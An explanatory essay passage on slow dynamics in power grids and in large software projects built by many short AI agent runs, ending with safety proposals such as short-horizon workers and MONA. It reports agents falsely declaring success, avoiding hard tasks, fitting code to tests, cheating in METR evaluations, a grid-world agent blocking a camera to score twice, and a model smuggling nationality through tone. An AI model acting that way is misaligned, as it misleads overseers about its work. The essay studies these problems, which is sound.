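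A utility could not have dealt with this by looking after only its own equipment. Edwards (1996), in *Written Statement from The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power*, told a congressional subcommittee that the department had suffered from a disturbance that began a thousand miles away.

Weaker links between regions reduced the damping on the western grid, whereas a weaker link between rooms in the building makes the theory more accurate and does no harm. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues took a model that reproduces the 1996 blackout and disconnected each of the three lines between Oregon and California, one at a time. Damping fell from 4.8% to about 2% when either of two lines was disconnected, and to −4.1% when the third was. They also tested a standard model of two regions with two generators each. Going from two connecting lines to four raised the damping from 2.4% to 6.2% when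 the lines carried about 500 MW, but only from 4.9% to 5.3% when they carried 85 MW.

Several western operators now have standing instructions to switch in more lines when regions start to swing.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Operators in Spain used the same remedy on 28 April 2025. It damped the oscillations, but Spain and Portugal lost power half an hour after the first one.

*Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that at noon on 28 April 2025, wind and solar supplied about 70% of Spain's generation, and only ten conventional plants were continuously adjusting their output to control the voltage. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, already had some warning of slow swings, because its control-centre software had identified a small one at 0.2 Hz at 10:30, according to its report *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025).

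From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage oscillated at 0.63 Hz, mainly in Spain and Portugal. Bialek attributes this local problem to faulty controls at a solar plant. From 12:19 to 12:22, an oscillation between regions occurred at 0.21 Hz. Modern Power Systems reports that the whole Iberian Peninsula moved together against the rest of the continent. According to Maio, the damping of this oscillation became negative at around 12:19.

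The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol. They cut exports to France by 800 MW during the 0.63 Hz oscillation and by another 500 MW during the slower one. They also reconnected lines inside Spain, ten according to Bialek and eleven according to Venkatasubramanian and colleagues. Spanish operators also switched off some shunt reactors, which are coils that lower the voltage.

All three steps strengthen the coupling between regions. They also raise the voltage, because a power line both produces reactive power, which raises the voltage, and absorbs it, which lowers the voltage. The amount produced hardly depends on the current in the line, but the amount absorbed grows with the square of the current.

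| Step | How it stiffens the spring | Why the voltage rises |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting lines | Lower $X$ | The new lines produce reactive power, and the others carry less current |
| Cutting exports | Smaller $\delta$ | Lines carry less current and so absorb less |
| Switching off reactors | Higher $E_1$ and $E_2$ | The reactors no longer absorb reactive power |

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of the official European investigation by the association of Europe's grid operators, confirms that the measures successfully damped the oscillations while "naturally leading to voltage increase (still within operational range)". *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the same finding from the full report, which explains that connecting lines increases both damping and voltage.

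Studies disagree about how well the damping measures worked. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues show that damping rose from near zero to about 6% for the faster oscillation and about 4% for the slower one. The American research institute EPRI found damping close to zero and judged the measures relatively ineffective in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for. But EPRI measured damping during the oscillations, when it is expected to be low. Its stronger criticism is that oscillations kept returning that morning, so the measures did not fix the underlying cause. EPRI adds that starting generators with well-tuned stabilizers tends to damp swings between regions better than reconnecting lines does, and that not all of Spain's large generators had stabilizers.

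At 12:32 the swings were over and the voltage on the main network was below 420 kV, within its limits. Then it began to rise quickly. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when that output fell by about 500 MW, they absorbed less reactive power too. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, which cut off 355 MW of generation. The voltage on the transformer's 400-kV side was only 417.9 kV at that moment, still within limits. The overvoltage was on the other side, where it did not show in the main-network voltage that operators watched.

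Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for its neighbours. By 12:33:18 more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation had disconnected, and within six seconds the peninsula's grid had separated from the rest of Europe and collapsed. Overvoltage protection is also a local control, designed to protect equipment. Here it spread the failure, though many plants had also set it to trip too early.

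The oscillations therefore played a much less direct role than in 1996. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the final report found that they didn't directly cause the blackout but shaped the state in which it happened. The damping measures had raised the voltage. Some of the reactors that could have lowered it were off because operators had disconnected them minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, and there wasn't enough time to reconnect them by hand. But the investigators also blamed weak voltage control by conventional plants, Spain's unusually high voltage limit and the fixed behaviour of the renewable plants, and they named no single root cause.

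The control room operators were following the slow mode and had the authority and means to act on it. The failure was in a second variable, the voltage, which the same switches also changed. Once the voltage was out of control, manual action was too slow for the final 38 seconds, as Albustami and Taha note from the report, and only automatic equipment could have contained it. The investigators therefore recommended that more generators control their own voltage. They also called for a continent-wide framework to monitor the swings between regions and tune the stabilizers.

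## Large programs built by many short AI runs

The Simon–Ando theorem applies to software only by analogy, because nobody can write down equations for a large program as engineers can for a power grid. The program's components are its modules, and a change inside one sometimes forces changes in others. Somebody has to find and repair faults, because they don't die away by themselves as temperature differences do. A fault that stops the program from running usually gets attention within minutes, while a gradual loss of order can continue for months.

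In early 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor each described a large program that AI agents had written. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop. The text it can take in at once, called its context, is limited, and a new run starts without the context of earlier runs. Most of the agents in these projects therefore worked over short horizons.

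### OpenAI's Friday clean-ups

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a team at OpenAI started from an empty folder in August 2025. The engineers described tasks to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and wrote none of the code themselves. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside the company. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, oversaw roughly 1,500 pull requests, or proposed changes to the code.

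In each run, an agent handles one task. It writes the change, tries it out in its own copy of the application, responds to comments from other agents and often merges the result itself. Engineers can review the change but don't have to. Some runs last more than six hours.

The agents copied whatever patterns they found in the code, including poor ones. Each copy matched the code around it, so the next agent had no reason to object. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Lopopolo reports that this cleanup didn't scale.

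A fixed amount of cleaning can stop being enough. Suppose, for example, that copying increases the number of bad patterns by 10% a week and engineers can remove 20 every Friday. If the week starts with 150 bad patterns, copying adds 15, so the number falls. If it starts with 250, copying adds 25, and the number keeps rising each week. If clean-up work instead grows with the program and removes 15% of the bad patterns each week, the number is multiplied by $1.10\times0.85=0.935$ every week, so it shrinks from any starting level.

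OpenAI now uses agents to do the cleaning. The engineers wrote rules, called "golden principles", into the repository, the shared folder that holds the program and its documents. At regular intervals, background runs of Codex look for code that breaks the rules, update a quality grade for each part of the program and propose small repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. Lopopolo gives no figures for how many bad patterns remain, but reports that the team now catches them daily instead of letting them spread for days or weeks.

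Other measures limit the links between modules. Each business area of the product, such as its settings, has the same set of layers, from basic data types up to the user interface, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Logins, usage measurements and other functions that every area needs enter each area through a single interface. Automatic checks reject any other link, and the error messages include instructions for fixing it.

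| Measures that limit coupling | Measures that track or correct drift |
|---|---|
| One-way dependencies between layers | Quality grades for each business area and layer |
| A single interface for functions that every area needs | Regular runs that find and repair code that breaks the rules |
| Checks on the form of data where it enters a module | Regular runs that find and repair outdated documents |
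| | A list of known faults that the team has put off repairing |

The checks on links run automatically and need no memory of earlier versions, so they can screen the work of every AI run. The quality grades are useful mainly when compared with earlier grades, and updating them occasionally is enough.

One golden principle tells agents to use shared packages of helper code instead of writing their own. This reduces drift by preventing many slightly different versions from diverging, but it increases coupling, because a fault in a shared package can affect all the modules that use it.

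The agents rely on a persistent record because they can't use anything outside the repository, such as a decision engineers made in a chat. The team first tried one large file of instructions, but it crowded out the task and soon went out of date. Agents now start with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents, including plans with logs of progress and decisions.

People still set the priorities and had to recognise a bad pattern before anyone could write a rule against it. The recurring runs are therefore good at catching kinds of drift that someone has already noticed. Lopopolo doesn't know how coherent the architecture of a program written entirely by agents will remain over years.

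### Anthropic's compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, Carlini describes how sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C programming language into processor instructions. They produced about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three processor families, but for one of them it relies on another compiler for one early step.

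No agent was in charge. Each agent chose a task, completed it and merged its changes with the other agents' work, and then a new session started with an empty context. To claim a task, an agent put a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system Git forced the second to choose another. Agents also kept progress files so that later sessions could find out what had been done and what had failed.

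Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. As long as many tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one to fix. To save time, an agent could run a random sample of 1% or 10% of the tests. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, so an agent could tell whether its changes had broken something.

This division of work failed when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the agents knew the fault involved the files their compiler had handled and could narrow it down.

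Carlini made a module testable by surrounding it with code from a trusted compiler, much as Courtois had made one solvable by closing it off from the rest of the machine. The separation was again imperfect, because some pairs of files failed together even though each file worked alone. Finding those pairs required a further search.

Near the end of the project, agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini set up continuous integration, which tests changes automatically as agents submit them, and enforced stricter rules against breaking existing code. But new features and bug fixes still frequently broke working features when Carlini tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations. Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. Growing coupling between the compiler's parts could also explain the breakages, but Carlini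 didn't measure the coupling.

Several agents worked on the program as a whole. One merged duplicate code, another criticised the design and made structural changes, and a third maintained the documentation. But Carlini was the one who noticed that breakages were becoming more frequent and changed the tests in response.

Lattner (2026), who built the C compiler Clang, reviewed the resulting compiler in *The Claude C Compiler* and found a coherent textbook design, comparable to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. The first major change to the code had already set out the basic architecture, so later sessions could work within a division into modules that compiler engineers had developed over decades.

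Lattner also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than solving the general problem, and expects the compiler to do poorly on code unlike its tests. The compiler's bug reports appear to support this. Someone who looked only at its 99% pass rate on most test suites would have missed the weakness.

### Cursor's browser

Cursor's agents tried to build a web browser, FastRender, and wrote over a million lines of code in about a week. Wilson Lin, the project's engineer, told Willison (2026) in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak.

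Lin started with a single agent. It wrote a detailed plan for the browser, and Lin repeatedly told it to keep going. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin recalls that the agent lost track of what it was doing and often declared success when the browser was far from finished.

Cursor next tried a team of equals. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them achieved about as much as two or three. Removing the lock reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the project as a whole.

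Anthropic's agents also had equal status and used locks, so a flat team can work. Each lock covered one task instead of a file that everyone needed, and a long list of failing tests broke the project into small jobs with clear results. The agents got stuck too when they reached the Linux kernel and could no longer divide the work this way.

Cursor then gave its agents different roles. Planners study the program and create tasks, and they can appoint sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker completes one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Cursor later removed the judge. In the final design, a worker finishes by sending its planner a note about what it did, what it found and any concerns.

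The team also decided to tolerate small errors. When it required every change to be completely correct, a single typo could stop all progress, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. Without that requirement, Lin says, the number of errors stayed low and steady because agents soon fixed them.

A steady stream of quickly fixed errors resembles a steady push on a fast mode. If agents introduce 50 errors an hour and each lasts six minutes on average, there will be about five errors at any moment, however long the project runs. But if the errors arise independently, the program will be error-free only about 0.7% of the time. That may help explain why a blogger at emsh.cat checked about 100 past versions of the browser and found none that compiled cleanly. Lin suggests that an agent should regularly take a snapshot of the program and fix the snapshot's remaining errors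 before release.

Cursor soon published instructions for building the browser. When Willison (2026) followed them on 19 January, the browser worked and pages were readable, though it had visible faults such as a garbled tab title and a misplaced icon.

The architecture was harder to repair. Lin reports that the first simple version of the browser ended up with a structure that couldn't grow into a full browser, and blames the original instructions. In *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), Software Improvement Group rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. It estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a program with a good rating. It gave the architecture 2.1 out of 5 because its parts were too tightly coupled. The company sells the software it used for the analysis, but its findings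 fit Lin's account.

Some workers also left temporary fixes behind. One needed a JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs a page's scripts, while other agents were still building one. It added an existing engine, QuickJS, to use until the new one was ready. This was a sensible way to finish its task, but someone else would have to remember to replace QuickJS.

Planners kept track of unfinished work, while people dealt with the larger faults between runs. Nobody could redirect a run once it had started, so Lin's team stopped it or wrote better instructions for the next one. A later run split the browser into many self-contained packages. The program was badly broken for a few days. Once the agents had it working again, they got several times as much done because they spent less time waiting for code to compile.

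### Agents that lose track of the goal

A persistent agent may not be the best choice for following slow changes, because the longest-running agents in Cursor's experiments had trouble following even their own goals. Lin calls this drift too, although it is a change in the agent's attention to its goal rather than in an aggregate variable of the program.

At one stage, Cursor gave a single agent, the executor, continuous responsibility for the project. It planned, assigned tasks, checked on workers, reviewed and merged code, and decided when the project was finished. Cursor tried to keep it on course with reminders and by having it summarise its history when its context filled up. It was also supposed to rewrite its notes often instead of just adding to them. But the executor sometimes paused for no reason, did the workers' jobs itself or declared the project finished too early. Lin thinks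 it had too many roles at once.

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) offered a more general explanation. An agent that does a whole project alone has to keep both the overall goal and the details of its current task in its limited context, so it either loses sight of the goal or does the task less well. A fresh start clears away the accumulated details, and the agent can reread the goal from a written record.

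This evidence suggests that persistence alone is not a cure. In January, Cursor still needed to restart its agents periodically "to combat drift and tunnel vision". But its final design still makes one agent, a root planner, responsible for the entire goal throughout the project. The planner does no coding, so the details of the code don't fill its context.

The problem also depends on the model. Lin found GPT-5.2 much better at staying focused over long periods than Claude Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Later models may need fewer restarts.

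### Larger teams later in 2026

In July Cursor compared its old system with a new one. Each had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code or the tests Cursor would use to grade the result. The clearest contrast came when both systems used the model Grok 4.5. In the table, a merge conflict means two agents made changes that Git or its replacement couldn't combine automatically.

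| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

In the old run, 1,173 different agents worked on the most contested file. Such files grow gradually because each agent adds only a little code and none is responsible for the total size. In the new system, a worker can flag an overgrown file, which blocks further changes to it until another agent has split it up.

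The three SQL packages came from planners that had unknowingly designed the same thing in different ways. Planners in the new system record their decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision references the document, and the compiler checks the reference. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the references show which code has to change.

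With Claude Fable 5 as the planner and a cheaper model for the workers, both systems eventually passed every test. The old system wrote 64,305 lines of code for the database engine and the new one wrote 9,908, a difference that the test results alone would not reveal. Cursor changed many things between the systems, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped most.

Another large project translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another, and a person watched for slow problems. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that 64 copies of an early version of Fable 5 wrote more than a million lines in 11 days. Bun's co-founder, Jarred Sumner, spent most of those days reading the agents' output for problems (quoted in Willison, 2026). When he found one, Claude edited the loop that controlled the agents,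 which could prevent the same mistake in later runs.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that took 28.7 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, and all of them used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Early attempts at a previous version of the project failed because the agents lost track of its state. Even in the new project, an automatic system sent the lead 19 reminders of the remaining time and encouraged it to continue.

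Mathematics in Lean is unusually easy to divide. An agent can use a proved statement without knowing how another agent proved it, so changes inside a proof need not affect anything else. The agents also received a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier project, so they didn't have to find the whole decomposition themselves. Proofs that pass Lean's check can still differ in length. The earlier proof passed at 13 million lines, seven times the length of the new one.

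### A million steps with nothing to track

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a task into the shortest possible pieces. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The aim of the puzzle is to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves, and MAKER made all of them without an error.

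Each call to a language model handles one move. The model receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. It has no other information about earlier moves.

Several independent calls vote on each move. MAKER collects answers until one leads every other by $k$ votes, and discards any answer that is very long or badly formatted, since these are signs of confusion. If each answer is correct with probability $p$ and there is only one possible wrong answer, the vote picks the correct move with probability

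$$
\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}
$$

With $p=0.999$ and no voting, a perfect solution is practically impossible. With the three-vote lead that MAKER required, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves correctly is about 99.9%.

The disks in the puzzle move at different rates. The smallest moves every second turn, while the largest moves only once, halfway through. Every call receives the exact position of every disk, so the model doesn't have to infer the largest disk's position from a trend.

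A standard strategy for an even number of disks alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. To choose the right move, a worker needs to know only the current position and whether the previous move involved the smallest disk. Correct moves therefore can't leave behind a hidden deviation that builds up over thousands of steps, so there is no slow variable to track.

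A million-line program has no comparably short and complete description. An agent can read only part of it at a time, and a change that correctly completes a task can still make the program slightly harder to extend.

Whether the AI runs can get each step right matters more than the number of steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied a similar method to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a line. With 13 pieces in each block, the solution has only 195 moves, but the method failed with o4-mini when each call chose a single move and voting was used.

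The model was reliable on most moves but gave wrong answers more than half the time on a few hard ones. Voting makes errors on those hard moves more likely. If the chance $p$ that a single answer is correct is 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct move to about 23%. After a wrong move, the next call starts from the wrong position and has no record that would let it recover. Pushkin and Abbé got the model through the 13-piece puzzle by having it look eight moves ahead whenever the first votes disagreed, then combining predictions that started from the current position and the one before it.

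In both experiments the researchers supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between executing a plan and having the insight to find one, and they tested only execution. They also decided in advance what counted as a step. The agents that built the browser and the database had to work out how to divide the job as they went along, and some of their most serious mistakes were in how they divided it.

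## The proposal to run long projects with short-horizon AI workers

AI agents build software in short runs mainly because a model can take in only so much text at once. Some safety researchers would keep the runs short even without that limit. They worry that an AI pursuing a goal over years would have both the time and a reason to gain influence, or to hide its activities from people who might stop it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

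1. An AI judged only on near-term results has less reason to pursue long-run plans of its own.
2. Long projects divide into short pieces.
3. So people can have much of the benefit of long projects without building long-horizon agents.

The first premise depends on how training works. Gaining influence usually takes effort now and brings benefits later, and training that never counts the later benefits doesn't reinforce the effort. The premise is limited to "less reason" because a model can pick up long-run aims elsewhere, for instance from the human writing it learned from.

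The objection from slow dynamics is that every piece can succeed while effects between the pieces accumulate. Suppose each piece takes a day, passes its tests and makes every later change take 1% more work. Few reviewers would reject a day's work over 1%. But after 100 pieces a change takes 2.7 times as much work as at the start, and after 200 pieces 7.3 times as much. To stop the rise, somebody has to notice it and get the workers to accept slower daily progress. If that takes an agent that cares about the state of the project next year, the proposal needs the kind of agent it was meant to avoid.

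### Projects that can change hands

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls a long task "tag-team-able" if a smart generalist who has never seen it could take over partway through and carry on smoothly after a short look at the previous worker's notes. He expects AI models to become able to do such tasks, however long they are, but doesn't think this would be enough for AI to transform the world. People who build a new company or an unusual piece of software spend weeks and months absorbing a mass of connected facts about it that appear nowhere on the internet. A model has to fit these facts into its context instead.

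The cost of a handover depends on how long the newcomer has to read. If each worker stays $T$ hours and spends $c$ of them reading, the project takes

$$
\frac{T}{T-c}
$$

times as many hours as it would take one worker who already knew everything. With eight-hour shifts and one hour of reading, that is only 14% more.

If each shift added three minutes to the next worker's reading, the 141st worker would spend the whole shift reading, and by then the team would have done about 490 hours of useful work. The team could finish a 400-hour project in 80 shifts, compared with 50 for a single persistent worker, but it could never finish a 500-hour one.

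In a nearly decomposable project, the reading needn't grow like this, because a worker has to know only one module in detail and a few aggregate numbers about the rest. But the workers may not know which numbers those are, so a project can look easy to hand over in hindsight even though nobody could tell at the time which notes to keep.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more optimistic about some kinds of work. In 2026 Greenblatt estimated that public models could already do, about half the time, certain software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. These tasks need few new ideas, and their results are easy to check. The AI writes tests and keeps fixing whatever fails, so most of its mistakes don't last.

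Another researcher replied that this might reflect the tasks more than the AI, since a huge team of people who each stayed for a few days could probably do them too, without a very large slowdown. Greenblatt broadly agreed and proposed a more precise comparison, in which an AI has a one-week horizon if it has an even chance of matching a team whose members each leave after a week and who together may use about a hundred times the normal amount of labour. Greenblatt added that AI might soon be especially good at working this way, since models can quickly take in the state of a project from a clearly written account, but was unsure how much such a team could achieve on the tasks that matter most.

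The slow-dynamics objection came up in the same exchange. The researcher who thought the slowdown might be modest also expected such a team to write hard-to-maintain code and to make a huge number of mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover. Cursor's browser fits that description well.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts the second premise. Wentworth argues that dividing a problem well is a large part of solving it, so a plan that starts by splitting the problem up skips the hard part. The AI-written compiler inherited its division into modules, while Cursor's planners had to find their own and ended up with three SQL packages.

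Eric Drexler and Paul Christiano have been more optimistic about dividing work. Drexler has long argued that advanced AI can consist of many separate services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources. Christiano has explored an extreme version in which a person answers a hard question by delegating parts of it to copies of themselves, who can delegate further.

Part of this disagreement is about how well bureaucracies work. Someone who thinks bureaucracies lose information will expect little from one made of AIs, though the successes of bureaucracies rarely make the news. In a bureaucracy that works, people can ignore a bad division of labour when it gets in the way. A strict scheme that gives each worker one question and nothing else doesn't allow this. Cursor's later system restored a little of this flexibility by letting workers flag overgrown files.

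### How long a short piece can be

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. The model usually works several times faster.

This measure suits the proposal well. METR excludes tasks that split trivially into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. METR also compares the models with recent hires, contractors and other people who are new to the project, as every short-horizon worker is.

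Time horizons have become hard to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's horizon depended heavily on how cheating was scored. It was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

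METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Faisal's summary, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind these figures are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier method in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same error applied to the new figure, a reported horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

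Time horizons estimated from everyday work at AI companies are much shorter than those estimated from benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Faisal puts those internal horizons at about 16 and 9 minutes, which implies benchmark-based estimates of roughly nine and six hours.

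A short piece of work can now be a week long if it is well specified and easy to check, but may have to be only minutes long if it isn't. A 2,000-hour project needs only 50 week-long pieces. A 50% success rate can be enough, because each piece takes two attempts on average if a reviewer can reliably recognise failures. The reviewer is therefore the weak point, especially for slow effects, which are easy to miss in any one piece.

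Reviewing for slow effects also takes judgment, which is a weaker area for models. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding which slow variable to monitor in a project is more like designing an evaluation than fixing a failing test.

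### Reading back, predicting ahead and being paid

A model that can do a week's work doesn't necessarily have goals that extend into the following week. "Long horizon" can refer to how far back a worker reads, how far ahead it has to predict, or how far in the future an outcome can be and still affect its reward. The first premise of the safety argument is only about the reward horizon.

| Worker in the two-room building | Reads back | Predicts ahead | Reward reaches |
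|---|---|---|---|
| Caretaker watching the thermometer | One shift | Minutes | End of the shift |
| Reviewer of the temperature log | Years | Months | Today's report |
| Manager with a bonus for next year's heating bill | Years | Months | Next year |

The reviewer is a counterexample to the strong form of the objection. At hour 100 the first room is at 20.6 degrees. A reviewer who reads the log from the beginning can see the trend and predict that the room will fall below 20 degrees at about hour 125. This takes a long memory and a forecast, but the reviewer can still collect the day's pay and never think about the building again.

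However, someone has to decide at hour 100 whether the report deserves a reward. The employer could wait until hour 125 and reward accuracy, but the reward would then depend on what happens over those 25 hours. A reviewer who had made a prediction for hour 120 could earn the reward by opening a window at hour 119 to make the prediction come true.

A better method is to test the reviewer on past data. The employer hides the second half of the log, asks the reviewer to forecast it from the first half, and immediately compares the forecast with the hidden readings. The reviewer can't change readings taken last week. This tests general forecasting skill, but a reviewer who passes could still be wrong about today, for example because someone has just propped open a door between the rooms.

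The remaining option is to have someone judge the reasoning in the report as it stands. This keeps the reward short-horizon, but makes it depend on how well the judge can assess that reasoning.

A weaker form of the objection still holds, because knowing about a slow effect doesn't give anyone a reason to act on it. Suppose a shortcut saves a programmer an hour today but slows later programmers by three minutes a day for a hundred days, or five hours in all. A programmer judged only on today's work will take the shortcut even after reading a perfect forecast of the delay. Today's reward therefore has to account for the long-run harm, and MONA is the main published proposal for doing this in training.

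### Approval in place of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") as a variant of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. Their paper, *MONA*, cites Christiano's 2014 idea of approval-directed agents as a forerunner. Such agents aim to take actions their overseer would approve of.

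In ordinary reinforcement learning, training at step $i$ favours the action that leads to the largest total of present and future rewards,

$$
r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots
$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. In MONA it favours the action with the largest

$$
r^I_i+r^A_i
$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Events after the step do not count. For the programmer's shortcut, the immediate reward is 1 hour. An overseer who foresees the damage gives an approval of −5, so the total is −4 and training discourages the shortcut. An overseer who expects only half an hour of damage gives −0.5, so the total is +0.5 and training encourages it.

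In the clearest experiment, an agent in a small grid world has to push a box into a hole. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. But there are two boxes, and the agent can block the camera's view with one, then push both into the hole and score twice. If later points count in full, cheating earns a higher score as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

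Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps over which training optimised reward. MONA uses only one step. With one step, the immediate reward alone gives the agent no reason to walk towards a box, because every move before the last push carries the same 0.01 penalty. The agent was guided by the approval, which favoured moves along the intended route because it came from a policy that does the job as intended. The agent trained this way pushed in a single box. Agents trained over more steps learned to block the camera, although they received the same approval.

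They then added random noise to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. With this noise, the agent needed a longer optimisation horizon to do the job well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the cheat.

This is good evidence for the first premise, within a toy world. Farquhar and colleagues also prove a general version. An agent has a "control incentive" over something if it could score higher by setting that thing directly. An ordinary agent has such an incentive over all future states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only over the present state, its immediate reward and the approval it receives. So a MONA agent still has a reason to fool the overseer about the current step, but no reason to prepare a deception that would benefit it later.

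The experiment is less informative about slow effects, because whoever designed the approval already knew the right behaviour. Training on real long-run outcomes could teach an agent to avoid a harmful shortcut that no human had understood, since the harm would eventually affect its reward. A MONA agent learns to avoid only what its overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. Their example is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant, and which MONA would probably not have found. In early 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems, and offered it as preparation for much more capable ones.

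Another of their experiments shows the danger of improving the overseer's foresight by looking at what actually happens. A language model reviewed invented loan applications in two steps, first rewriting each one without the applicant's nationality and then deciding from the rewritten text alone. In the rigged data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA it didn't, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

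They then had a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision from the rewritten text, and used the result as the approval instead of judging the text itself. The smuggling came back, even though training still optimized only one step ahead.

For a long project, this means an overseer can't wait to see whether a piece of work caused drift and then reward or punish the worker for it. To judge the work, the overseer can use records of earlier projects, hold a prediction market or commission a research study, as long as the outcome of the worker's own action doesn't affect the reward. Farquhar and colleagues also advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately. Such a step could be much shorter than the week of work a model can now do.

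MONA doesn't address goals that a model gets from outside this training. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, that short-sighted training may matter little if a model has learned to pursue goals while working. They concede that a model with a strong "character" might cheat over several steps even though its MONA training never rewarded doing so.

### Whether the team is itself an agent

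Even if no worker cares about next year, the whole arrangement might act as if it did. The record preserves information, the reviewers forecast, the planners set tasks, and the workers carry them out. Together they provide everything needed to control a slow variable, and the arrangement can outlast any of its members. Replacing one persistent agent with a team that behaves the same way would add little safety.

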